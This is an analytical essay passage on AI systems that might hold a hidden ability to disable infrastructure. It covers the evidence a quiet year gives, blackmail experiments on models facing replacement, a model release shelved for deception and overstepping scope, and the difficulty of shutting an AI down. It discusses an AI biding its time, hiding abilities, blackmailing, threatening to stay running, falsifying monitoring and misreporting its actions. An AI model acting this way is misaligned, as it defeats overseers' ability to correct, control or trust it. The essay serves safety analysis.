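The AI also has to stay in use long enough to take its opportunity. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of GPT-6 Astra's release. A model that might be out of use within a year can't count on better odds in three years, unless it expects its successors to share its goals and know what it knew. Its odds might also get worse as defenders improve.

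### What a quiet year proves

If an AI able to disable global infrastructure would probably have done so by now, the fact that infrastructure still works is evidence that no such AI exists. This evidence is stronger if such an AI would have been very likely to act.

Suppose someone starts the year 90% confident that no AI has the ability. They think there is a 5% chance that an AI has it and is 90% likely to use it within the year, and a 5% chance that an AI has it and won't use it that year. The year then passes without an attack.

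| Possibility | At the start | Chance of a quiet year | After one quiet year | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI has the ability | 90% | 100% | 94.2% | 94.7% |
| An AI has it and would probably use it | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| An AI has it and wouldn't use it | 5% | 100% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The overall chance of a quiet year was 95.5% (0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05). After one quiet year, the chance that an AI has the ability falls from 10% to about 5.8% (0.055 ÷ 0.955), and more than nine-tenths of that is the chance that it has the ability but wouldn't have used it. Fifty more quiet years would only lower the 5.8% to 5.3%, provided that the AI would have held back all that time.

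An AI with this ability might not use it because its values rule out an attack (restraint) or because it is waiting for better odds (patience). A year without an attack doesn't help distinguish the two, because either one makes such a year certain. Someone who thought in January that restraint was four times as likely as patience should still think so in December.

To tell a patient AI from a restrained one, people would need to know what it would do if its chances of success improved. A tester could simulate a very good opportunity, but a patient AI that recognised the test would decline, just as a restrained one would.

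These results depend heavily on the starting figures. If 9 of the original 10 percentage points had been for an AI that would probably act, and only 1 for an AI that wouldn't, the chance that an AI has the ability would have fallen to about 2% after a quiet year. A quiet year is therefore strong evidence against an AI that is both able and eager to attack.

### Is the idea unfalsifiable?

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument with a reply that some religious philosophers give to the problem of evil. Their critics argue that some suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, which counts against the existence of a good and all-powerful God. "Sceptical theists" answer that humans know too little to make this inference. Danaher argues that Bostrom's argument similarly prevents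 us from inferring that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe in tests.

Bostrom's idea that an AI could pretend to be less intelligent than it is could lead to an absurd amount of suspicion. Danaher asks how we know that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing computer, isn't already biding its time. He compares this to David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people accept as logic but ignore in daily life. One conclusion is that Bostrom's idea needs revising. Another is that Bostrom is right and people have even more reason to be cautious about building advanced AI.

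In the table, a year without an attack raises the probability that an AI has the ability and doesn't use it only from 5% to 5.2%. It is therefore a mistake to become much more suspicious of an AI the longer it behaves well, or to treat its good behaviour as proof that it lacks the ability. The original 5% has to come from other evidence, including tests of skill and lists of what the AI can access. The suggestion that Watson secretly had the ability sounds silly because nobody had such evidence about it. The question is less silly for a model that has taken over a well-secured network in every completed run, although that still doesn't show the model has any reason to attack.

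Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to a more recent argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, the cookies could be part of a plot to poison the staff. Without specific evidence of a plot, though, nobody should believe in one. They think the same of hidden malice in today's AI models, which millions of people use every day. (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published the essay on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, and open it by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world.)

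The argument works well against the claim that current models are probably plotting, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the possibility. We trust a colleague's cookies because we have long experience of colleagues, and very few of them poison people. We have only a few years' experience of capable AI agents, and some of those agents have already broken into other people's systems.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. Systems at the intermediate stages will sometimes misbehave, and people will notice and correct the problem, as they have with earlier models. This is a more serious problem for the idea of a treacherous turn. People would get no warning only if every AI with harmful goals were either too weak to try anything or patient enough to wait, and none misjudged its chances and acted too soon.

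The incidents of 2026 are some evidence for their view. The agents that exceeded their limits exposed themselves for little gain, and an AI with a long-term plan would be unlikely to do that for a test score. But people catch impatient agents more easily than patient ones, and correcting the misbehaviour they find might leave behind the kinds that are harder to detect.

### How models behave under pressure

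Experiments can show more directly what makes a model act harmfully. In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic had also given the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that the fictional company no longer shared. Many of the models blackmailed the executive without being told to.

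| Model | Blackmail with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | With the threat only | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 0% |

In the last column, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone without a threat or a conflict. This fits Carlsmith's comparison, in which a model that behaves well while its ordinary work is going well may behave very differently when *B* falls. If so, months of good behavior would be poor evidence of what the same model would do if somebody decided to replace it. In a separate scenario with a goal conflict but no threat, however, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor at least some of the time.

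When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time, down from 96%. In a much more contrived scenario, most of the ten models Anthropic reported on were sometimes willing to cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. So, at least in simulations, their training hadn't ruled out even very serious harm.

The experiments have large limitations. Anthropic designed the situations so that blackmail looked like the only way for a model to protect its goals, and it put all the relevant facts close together, which may have made the idea unusually tempting. At the time, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The models are also old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiments show that some models would act under pressure, but they didn't test whether a model would wait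 when it could, because the executive planned to act the same day.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test before acting. The model blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. Tests may therefore understate how often models would misbehave in real use. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, and Anthropic cautioned that it couldn't be sure.

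More recent evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model's release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even when this could be unsafe.

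The model had also become less likely to give up on a hard task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. If training a model to persist makes it more willing to overstep those limits, developers could unintentionally weaken its restraint by making it more useful.

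GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't look like a patient AI. It overstepped to finish its work, and did so in tests, where OpenAI could see it. OpenAI then held back the release, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect. The model's inaccurate accounts of its actions are a more worrying sign that an AI could keep an ability secret, since a model that misreports small actions might misreport large ones. But they don't show that it was hiding a plan.

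The case also shows how quickly a model's propensity to break restrictions can change between versions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions, but its successor was worse at staying within scope. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. An operator who trusts a model because the last version never misused its access is assuming that the two behave alike, but a few months of further training can change a model's behavior.

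## Whether an unused ability is a danger in itself

A drunk driver who hurts nobody still puts other people at risk. An AI system that could disable infrastructure might be dangerous in the same way, because it could use the ability later. Some philosophers would object instead that people who live at the mercy of such a system are less free even if it never acts. The argument about risk depends heavily on how likely the system is to act, much more than the argument about freedom does.

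### The argument from risk

The argument about risk has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system has the ability to disable global infrastructure.
2. Whatever restrains the system can change.
3. The change may come without warning.
4. The harm may be hard to reverse.
5. The ability is therefore a risk now, although the system hasn't used it.

The first premise has the least support, since no published test shows a system with this ability. If it is false, the argument describes a possible future risk. The rest of this section mostly assumes it is true.

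Calling the ability a risk "now" means it has an expected cost even in years when nothing happens. If a system that could do $100 billion of damage had a 0.5% chance of doing so this year, the expected loss would be $500 million. Removing the ability for a year would be worth paying about that much, and probably more, because most people would accept a small certain loss to avoid the chance of a disaster.

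Retraining is the most ordinary way for a system's restraint to change. Developers produce new versions of their models every few months, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within its limits than the previous version. New instructions or circumstances can also change a model's behavior even if its weights stay the same. In Anthropic's experiments, no model blackmailed anyone until it faced a conflicting goal or a threat of replacement.

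Thieves could also copy a model and use it themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported concern among its panel participants that many AI laboratories still have security closer to that of a university or start-up. This leaves them open to outside intruders, disloyal staff and undetected break-ins.

A thief could remove a stolen model's refusals with a little further training. The copy would keep the original's skills but not its permissions or its connections to customers' networks. It would also lack any access the original had prepared, unless the thief also stole passwords or records of unreported flaws. Theft is therefore more worrying when the ability depends mostly on skill, as with a computer worm, than when it depends on access to hundreds of sites.

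Some of these changes would give more warning than others. A developer knows when it is retraining a model and can test the new version before release, which is how OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. A theft may go unnoticed, and a malfunction may be of a kind nobody has seen before. Even a clear warning helps only if people have time to act on it, and they could have very little if access to the infrastructure had been set up in advance.

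The harm also varies in how hard it is to reverse. Most of the computers in the CrowdStrike failure were working again within days, but a destroyed transformer can take many months to replace, and a death caused by a hospital losing power is permanent.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research make a similar argument in more detail. They describe a "state of vulnerability", which they compare to sitting on a powder keg. In this state, an advanced AI system either has enough capabilities, resources, affordances and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, or could get them by itself.

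People could create a state of vulnerability, for example by giving an AI system control of critical equipment to keep up with a competitor. An AI system could also create one by exploiting a flaw to get resources nobody meant it to have. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach this state eventually, because AI capabilities are growing and so are the economic and military rewards for using them in important places.

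In their account, the trigger is always some kind of malfunction, which can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as it should. Their example of a pure malfunction is that when users asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 what one very rare string of characters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute".

Stix and colleagues therefore claim that a state of vulnerability would remain unsafe even if the alignment problem were solved. A perfectly aligned system would still have to avoid pure malfunctions for as long as people used it, and nobody could prove in advance that it would. They conclude that people should assume a loss of control will happen eventually.

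Stix and colleagues are right that alignment doesn't prevent every fault, but most faults would not cause a disaster. A model that gives the wrong definition of a word has malfunctioned without endangering anyone. Disabling services on several continents might require thousands of correct steps, and a broken system seems unlikely to perform them by accident. Stix and colleagues show that most paths in their diagram end badly, but they don't estimate how likely each path is.

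Pure malfunctions are more dangerous in two situations. First, a system may already control so much equipment that one wrong command could cause widespread damage, as with the imaginary AI model that adjusts the pumps of 300 water companies. Second, a fault may damage the limits on a system's behavior while leaving its abilities intact. In Steinhardt's story of the runaway cyberattack, copying errors corrupted the limits on what the AI could target but didn't affect its hacking skill.

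Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "suspended" if it will happen eventually but hasn't happened yet. The system might still be gathering resources, or safeguards might be holding it back. People may not know they are in this situation, or why nothing has gone wrong. They have to reassess the danger whenever the system's capabilities, tendencies, access or use changes, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". But Stix and colleagues think that good enough testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do could in theory prevent a loss of control indefinitely.

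### A small chance, repeated for 50 years

A small yearly risk can add up. Suppose that a system's restraint has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, and that the system then uses its ability. If the chance stays the same and each year is independent, the chance that this happens within 50 years is:

1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 22%

The 0.5% figure is invented, and there is little reason to think the real one would stay constant for 50 years. Defenders may fix flaws and improve monitoring, while developers may build more capable systems and customers may give them more access. The table shows what happens if the yearly chance starts at 0.5% and then falls or rises by a twentieth of its value each year.

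| Yearly chance of release | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% a year | 3.9% | 8.8% |
| Stays at 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% |
| Rises by 5% a year | 6.1% | 65% |

The three assumptions give similar results for the first ten years and very different ones after fifty. The 22% figure shows that small risks accumulate, but it isn't a forecast.

Fast progress in AI doesn't settle which row is closest to the truth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares how fast AI capabilities and people's capacity to control them grow. It notes that safeguards can remain adequate for some time even if capabilities grow faster than control, and that a gap between the two may already be too wide even if it isn't growing. There is no agreed way to measure either capabilities or control.

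If the danger comes mainly from changes to the system, as Stix and colleagues suggest, it would make more sense to count changes than years. Four significant changes a year, each with a 0.5% chance of releasing the ability, would give a 63% chance of release within 50 years. A developer could reduce this risk by making fewer changes or by testing each one more carefully.

Uncertainty about how reliable the system's restraint is lowers the estimate of long-term risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the restraint will never fail and a 10% chance that it is weak, with a 5% chance of failing each year. The risk in the first year is again 0.5%, but the risk over 50 years is only about 9%, because it can't exceed the 10% chance that the restraint is weak.

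All these figures assume that some AI system has the ability throughout the 50 years. If defenders removed it after three years and no other system acquired it, a constant yearly risk of 0.5% would add up to only about 1.5%. Removing the ability early therefore prevents much more risk than the 0.5% faced in any one year.

### Living at something's mercy

Someone might accept that an AI system will almost certainly never use an ability and still object to the system having it. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. It belongs to a tradition called republicanism, which is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that liberty in this tradition means independence from arbitrary power.

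*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts as interference removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. A blackout removes many options, from running a shop to telephoning a relative.

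Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligent AI. Many researchers hope to make such a system friendly, but Sparrow objects that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A guarantee that the system would never want to harm us wouldn't satisfy him, because it still could if it wanted to. People would be free only if its design made harming them impossible, and he doubts anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

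Sparrow assumes that people couldn't stop a superintelligence. An AI that could disable infrastructure might be much less powerful. If its operators could reliably shut it down before it did any damage, it couldn't interfere "with impunity", and it would have less power over people. But if the ability were secret, the operators wouldn't know they had a reason to shut the system down.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. Citizens normally control powerful institutions by challenging their decisions, but they can't do this effectively if they can't tell when an interference is arbitrary. Rost therefore thinks better institutions alone wouldn't solve the problem of domination if the AI were permanently far more capable than people. This argument doesn't apply to a system that is merely excellent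 at hacking, since its operators can understand the damage a blackout does and may be able to restrict its access.

Secrecy removes much of what makes domination unpleasant. A slave watches the master's moods, and Sparrow expects people living under a superintelligence to try to please it. Nobody would do this for an AI whose power they didn't know about. Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Everyone would pass this test with a secretly dangerous AI, but only because they were mistaken about its power. That leaves only the claim that people are unfree because something could interfere with them, even though this possibility makes no difference to how they live.

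It is also unclear whether an AI can dominate anyone. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will or intentions and so can't be dominating agents, though they can transmit the will of their creators. If today's AI systems are like that, a secret ability might not involve domination, because the people who made the system don't know they have the power. Pettit also requires interference to be more or less intentional, so a blackout caused by a pure malfunction wouldn't count. Neither problem affects the argument from risk, because a blackout does the same damage whether or not it was intended.

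### Carter and Kramer's reply

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer don't think that being subject to unused power makes people unfree in itself. Moen associates them and Hillel Steiner with a "negative" view of liberty, on which people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them. On this view, another person's power can still reduce people's overall freedom by making interference more probable. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but hates the idea and lives in a cave instead. The giant takes away almost none of their freedom if he is almost certain not to interfere.

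On this view, an AI system with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a blackout reduces people's freedom a little, and a system that is certain never to cause one doesn't reduce it at all. The disagreement with Pettit is therefore greatest when the risk is zero.

Pettit's supporters have a good reply in the case of a person who keeps a bad-tempered partner calm with constant praise. If the praise makes interference less likely, Carter and Kramer's view may seem to imply that flattery has made the person freer. They answer that the person has lost the option of behaving as they like without flattering anyone. This problem doesn't arise with a secret AI ability, because nobody flatters a system they don't know is dangerous, so Carter and Kramer's view is more persuasive here than in the case of flattery.

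Carter also argues that the two theories usually agree in practice about how free people are. They would probably agree about AI too, for now, because nobody can show that the chance of a system using such an ability is zero. Both theories therefore give a reason to remove it. If someone could prove that a system would never act, Pettit's theory would still support removing the ability or putting it under people's control, while Carter and Kramer's would give no reason to spend money on doing either.

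In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies to Sparrow by comparing a superintelligence to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could stop it, so Sparrow's reasoning seems to imply that people should not want God to exist, even a God who never had intervened and never would. Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. In comments published by Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck accepts that a superintelligence might reduce our freedom, but denies that this would be bad if it were an agent that tried to give people as much freedom as possible.

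Luck's comparison is a serious problem for the claim that unchecked power is always bad for those subject to it. But it gives little reassurance about a real AI system, because the God in his argument is perfectly good by nature, while people have to infer an AI's character from tests that it may recognise as tests. People also can't have checked whether the system should have an ability they don't know about.

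### States that hold back

People already live with much unused destructive power. According to GovAI, some states may already be able to cause a $100 billion blackout. Fear of retaliation seems to restrain them in peacetime. If they have had this ability for years, then such an ability can exist for a long time without causing a disaster.

Fear of retaliation may not restrain an AI as it restrains a government, which has cities, an economy and officials who want to stay alive. An AI could lose its computers or be deleted, but this would deter it only if it cared and expected to survive if it did not attack. People would also have to work out that an AI was responsible, or they might retaliate against a rival country that had done nothing.

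States that hold nuclear weapons without using them aren't an entirely reassuring example. Few people think an arsenal is harmless just because its owner hasn't fired it. Governments spend a lot of money preventing accidents, unauthorised launches and misunderstandings, which only makes sense if an unused weapon is a risk.

Governments could even give AI systems this ability as a deterrent. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states have a reason to build AI agents that can attack other countries' electricity, fuel and water supplies. One use would be a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate without a human order if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. This might appeal most to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons.

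The owners of such a system would know about its unused ability, because somebody had built it on purpose. The system could still be dangerous if it misclassified an ordinary internet failure as an attack. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to want these agents as soon as possible, even before testing them fully. They also note that a rogue military robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, which software doesn't need.

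### Engineers with the keys

Many engineers could also do great damage at work. Someone who runs a water company's pumps or maintains a telephone network may need access that would let them shut the system down. Employers check these engineers and limit their access but still need them, and very few engineers sabotage anything.

This is a good argument against panicking about an AI system that works for one company. An AI may even be easier to supervise than an engineer, because its operator can record every command it gives and block the dangerous ones. The comparison with an engineer is weaker when the same model works for many companies.

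Suppose that 300 water companies each employ an engineer who has a 0.1% chance of sabotaging the pumps in a given year, and that the engineers act independently. There is about a 26% chance that at least one company suffers sabotage that year, but practically no chance that all of them do. Now suppose that one AI model runs the pumps at all 300 companies and has a 0.1% chance each year of sabotaging all of them at once. The expected number of sabotaged companies is 0.3 a year in both cases. But the engineers would probably cause an occasional local failure, which neighbouring companies could help to repair, while any sabotage by the AI would affect all 300 companies at the same time.

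If different companies used different models, the AI case would be more like the one with engineers, as long as the models didn't share faults or coordinate.

A group of engineers could conspire. Thomas Simpson argued that republican freedom is impossible because enough of a person's fellow citizens could always join together against them. Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject his argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Whoever is right about freedom, a conspiracy of 300 engineers would be very hard to organise, since they would have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret. This might be much easier for copies of one AI model, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

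### The skill that repairs

An AI that is good at finding flaws can reduce the danger this skill creates by helping people repair those flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform American cyber defences by finding flaws, responding to attacks and helping with recovery at machine speed. But CSIS thinks this will happen only if governments, companies and non-profits act quickly and deliberately.

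*Tipping the Scales* (2025) points out that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power. Defenders may be unable to afford to check everything they own, while an attacker can choose a small part. For example, if it costs $1,000 to search a program thoroughly, a company with 10,000 programs would have to spend $10 million to search them all. An attacker who needed a flaw in any one of them might find it after spending $10,000 to search ten.

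This disadvantage is smaller for widely shared software, because the company that makes an operating system can search it for flaws once and send the repair to everyone. Repair by AI therefore protects well against a worldwide computer failure, but it is less effective for old industrial equipment that companies rarely update.

Fixing software flaws doesn't help when an AI can cause harm without exploiting one. An AI that a water company has authorised to run its pumps can turn them off even if the software has no flaws. To reduce that risk, the company would have to limit what the AI can do without someone's approval.

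### Disruption is not extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and the loss of people's influence over their future. A severe global disruption doesn't automatically lead to any of them, because people live in many different places, some depend much less on modern infrastructure than others, and survivors can adapt and rebuild. Some arguments about AI therefore go too quickly from a cyberattack to the end of humanity.

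They therefore separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering afterwards:

chance of a catastrophe that ends in permanent loss = *p* × (1 − *Q*)

Here *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if one happens. On the very pessimistic assumption that every release in the 50-year example caused such a catastrophe, *p* would be 22%. If *Q* were 99%, the chance of a catastrophe followed by any of the permanent outcomes would be 0.22%. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either number.

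The formula leaves out permanent outcomes that happen without a catastrophe. For instance, people might gradually lose their influence over the future while infrastructure kept working. An AI that only threatened to use its ability might contribute to this, but Sienicki and Sienicki would still want an explanation of why people could never regain control.

Predicting extinction would require more evidence. If nobody has ended a blackout after a year, that doesn't show it is permanent. Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish a "bounded" loss of control, which people could contain at great cost, from a "strict" one, which ends in extinction. They found that published scenarios most often describe the bounded kind.

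Past recoveries may make people too optimistic, because in most of them nobody was trying to stop the repairs. An AI that caused a blackout might also attack the repair work.

Premise 4 requires only that the harm may be hard to reverse, so the argument from risk doesn't depend on extinction. If an AI could cut power to 100 million people for a week, that ability would be worth removing even if civilisation were certain to recover.

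## What a held ability would mean for control of AI

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. People use brute force to take what they want, so it succeeds only when used. The power to hurt is "most successful when held in reserve", because people will give up a lot to avoid pain. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who collects a ransom and returns the victim unharmed. He has done no physical damage, but the family paid because he could have.

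An AI system could benefit from being able to disable infrastructure even if it never did so. A blackout would rarely be useful to it, but a government that feared one might let the system keep running or give it more computers.

Schelling adds that the victim must know what the threatener wants and believe that giving in will prevent the harm. A driver who tries to hog the road relies on the other driver seeing him, so the tactic wouldn't work against an empty car.

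A secret ability gives an AI system no leverage until the system reveals it, because people can't fear an ability they don't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told anyone about it. Secrecy does give an AI system the advantage of surprise, because defenders don't repair flaws or disconnect equipment to stop an attack they aren't expecting.

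An AI that reveals such an ability may lose it. A tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but Green and Long point out that some military capabilities depend almost entirely on secrecy. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover some of that ability. Hacking has the same weakness, since a defender who learns of a flaw can repair it. Lindsay and Gartzke, in *Thermonuclear cyberwar*, conclude that cyber operations are "better used than threatened", and that the opposite is true of nuclear weapons.

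An AI system could announce that it can disable infrastructure and refuse to explain how, but people might not believe it. It could also demonstrate the effect and hide the method. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. An AI system might similarly cause a brief outage without revealing which flaw it had used, though engineers would investigate and might find it.

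Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that governments are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could replace it and if the enemy may be unable to counter it. By that reasoning, a flaw in old industrial equipment that nobody will ever patch is useful for making threats. A flaw in a phone's operating system is more useful for a surprise attack, because the manufacturer could fix it soon after it was revealed.

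### Shutting down a system that might retaliate

The imaginary security tool left flaws out of its reports to an electricity company, a cloud provider and a telephone operator. Suppose its developer decides on Monday to switch the tool off on Friday and replace it.

If nobody knows about the flaws the tool didn't report, they can't affect the decision to replace it. The tool may let the developer replace it, leaving the flaws unreported in customers' software. Or it may read about the plan in an email, as the models did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment, and attack before Friday. If it needs only a few hours to prepare, four days' notice is enough. A developer with any suspicion would do better to disconnect the tool before announcing the replacement.

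Now suppose that on Tuesday the tool claims it can black out several countries, and threatens to do so unless the developer keeps it running. It could be bluffing. As an invented example, suppose the developer previously saw a 1% chance that the tool had the ability. A tool with the ability would make this threat 20% of the time, and a tool without it would bluff 2% of the time. The chance that it has the ability is now:

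(0.01 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 9%

The claim is probably a bluff, but the developer can't ignore a 9% chance that it's true. If the model had already found thousands of flaws in public tests, the developer would have started with an estimate above 1%, and a bluff would also have been more believable.

The tool could prove its claim by naming one of the flaws. Engineers would then confirm and repair that flaw, and they would know to search the same customers' software for more, preferably with another developer's model. The demand would also point to the tool as its source, since few others would care whether it keeps running, though an outsider could forge the threat to cause trouble. Attribution also mattered in RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, where participants playing senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents had to establish who was responsible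 before they could shape an international response.

The tool might not carry out its threat. Once it is off, it can't do anything unless copies are running elsewhere or it has left behind software that acts by itself. An attack at that point also wouldn't bring it back. Schelling notes a similar problem with the American threat to destroy Soviet society after a surprise attack, since a hundred million deaths would do nothing to stop an attack that had already happened. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* explains that a threat requires both military capability and persuading the other side of the intention to use it. An automatic attack, like the "cyber dead hand" that some governments might want, would make the tool's threat more credible.

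Giving in has its own risks. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* observes that people have little reason to comply with a threat if the weapon might be used anyway. Let *r* be the chance that the tool attacks if the developer switches it off, and *u* the chance that it attacks in any one year if left running. Over *t* years, switching it off is less likely to lead to an attack if:

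*r* < 1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If *r* is 30% and *u* is 5%, the two risks are about equal after seven years (1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 30%). A developer who expects to keep the tool for longer than that should switch it off now. The chance that the tool is bluffing and the size of the blackout don't change the comparison, because they affect both risks equally.

The comparison assumes that *u* stays constant. Waiting may be better if the developer can use the extra time to find and repair the flaws. But the AI can also use that time to find more flaws, and it will have learned that threats work.

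An AI system can also be hard to switch off even if it threatens no one. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, notes that stopping an AI is sometimes dangerous, for example if it is fighting a war. If a telephone operator no longer employs engineers who can run its network without its AI tool, switching off the tool could cause the outage that the shutdown was meant to prevent.

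### Cutting the power

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a large AI model has no single off switch because it runs across many computers. Companies are building layers of defences to detect suspicious agents, stop them and shut down the resources they use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI overhauled its response system with the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would help against an AI with a very short lead time, when a person might take too long to decide, but it would also sometimes shut down a system that had done nothing wrong.

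In the United States, members of both parties have supported a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. According to the German broadcaster DW, an AI company would stop a rogue agent by disabling or slowing down various technical processes, not by using a physical switch. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to making companies build a kill switch. One danger is that an intruder who took it over could turn off AI systems that hospitals or electricity companies depended on.

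Companies may also be reluctant to use an off switch. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off a source of their own revenue, and that they responded to earlier warning signs by finding reasons to dismiss them.

If a company can't or won't act, the government might try to cut the electricity. The Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and lawfully. It treats cutting the power as the last of six steps.

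| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the AI | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Switch off the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
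| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies | They miss one of its connections |
| Cut power from the grid | Electricity company or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

Forcing a shutdown would realistically require a court order, which takes time. Cutting grid power is a weak fallback because data centres have backup supplies, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so a dangerous system could be in a smaller and less visible data centre than the one where it was trained.

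Several of these steps could fail at once because an AI that wanted to keep running would have reason to deceive its operators, falsify their monitoring and get extra passwords. Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional agent that a medium-sized company has trained for commercial hacking. Over several weeks, it breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies, and collects payments that it describes as consulting fees. The company's records show nothing wrong because the agent has falsified them.

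Cutting the power to an AI agent would stop it if it had no copies elsewhere, but wouldn't remove the access it had prepared. Any passwords it had created would still work until somebody cancelled them, and another attacker might find them first.

Colgan and colleagues are most concerned with moderately dangerous systems, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. They also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. A held ability might be even harder to handle in court than their example, since the government would have to justify shutting down a system that hadn't yet attacked anyone.

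### Remedies that cause outages

Some people have considered much more drastic measures against an AI that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI threatens human well-being on a large scale or the survival of the US government.

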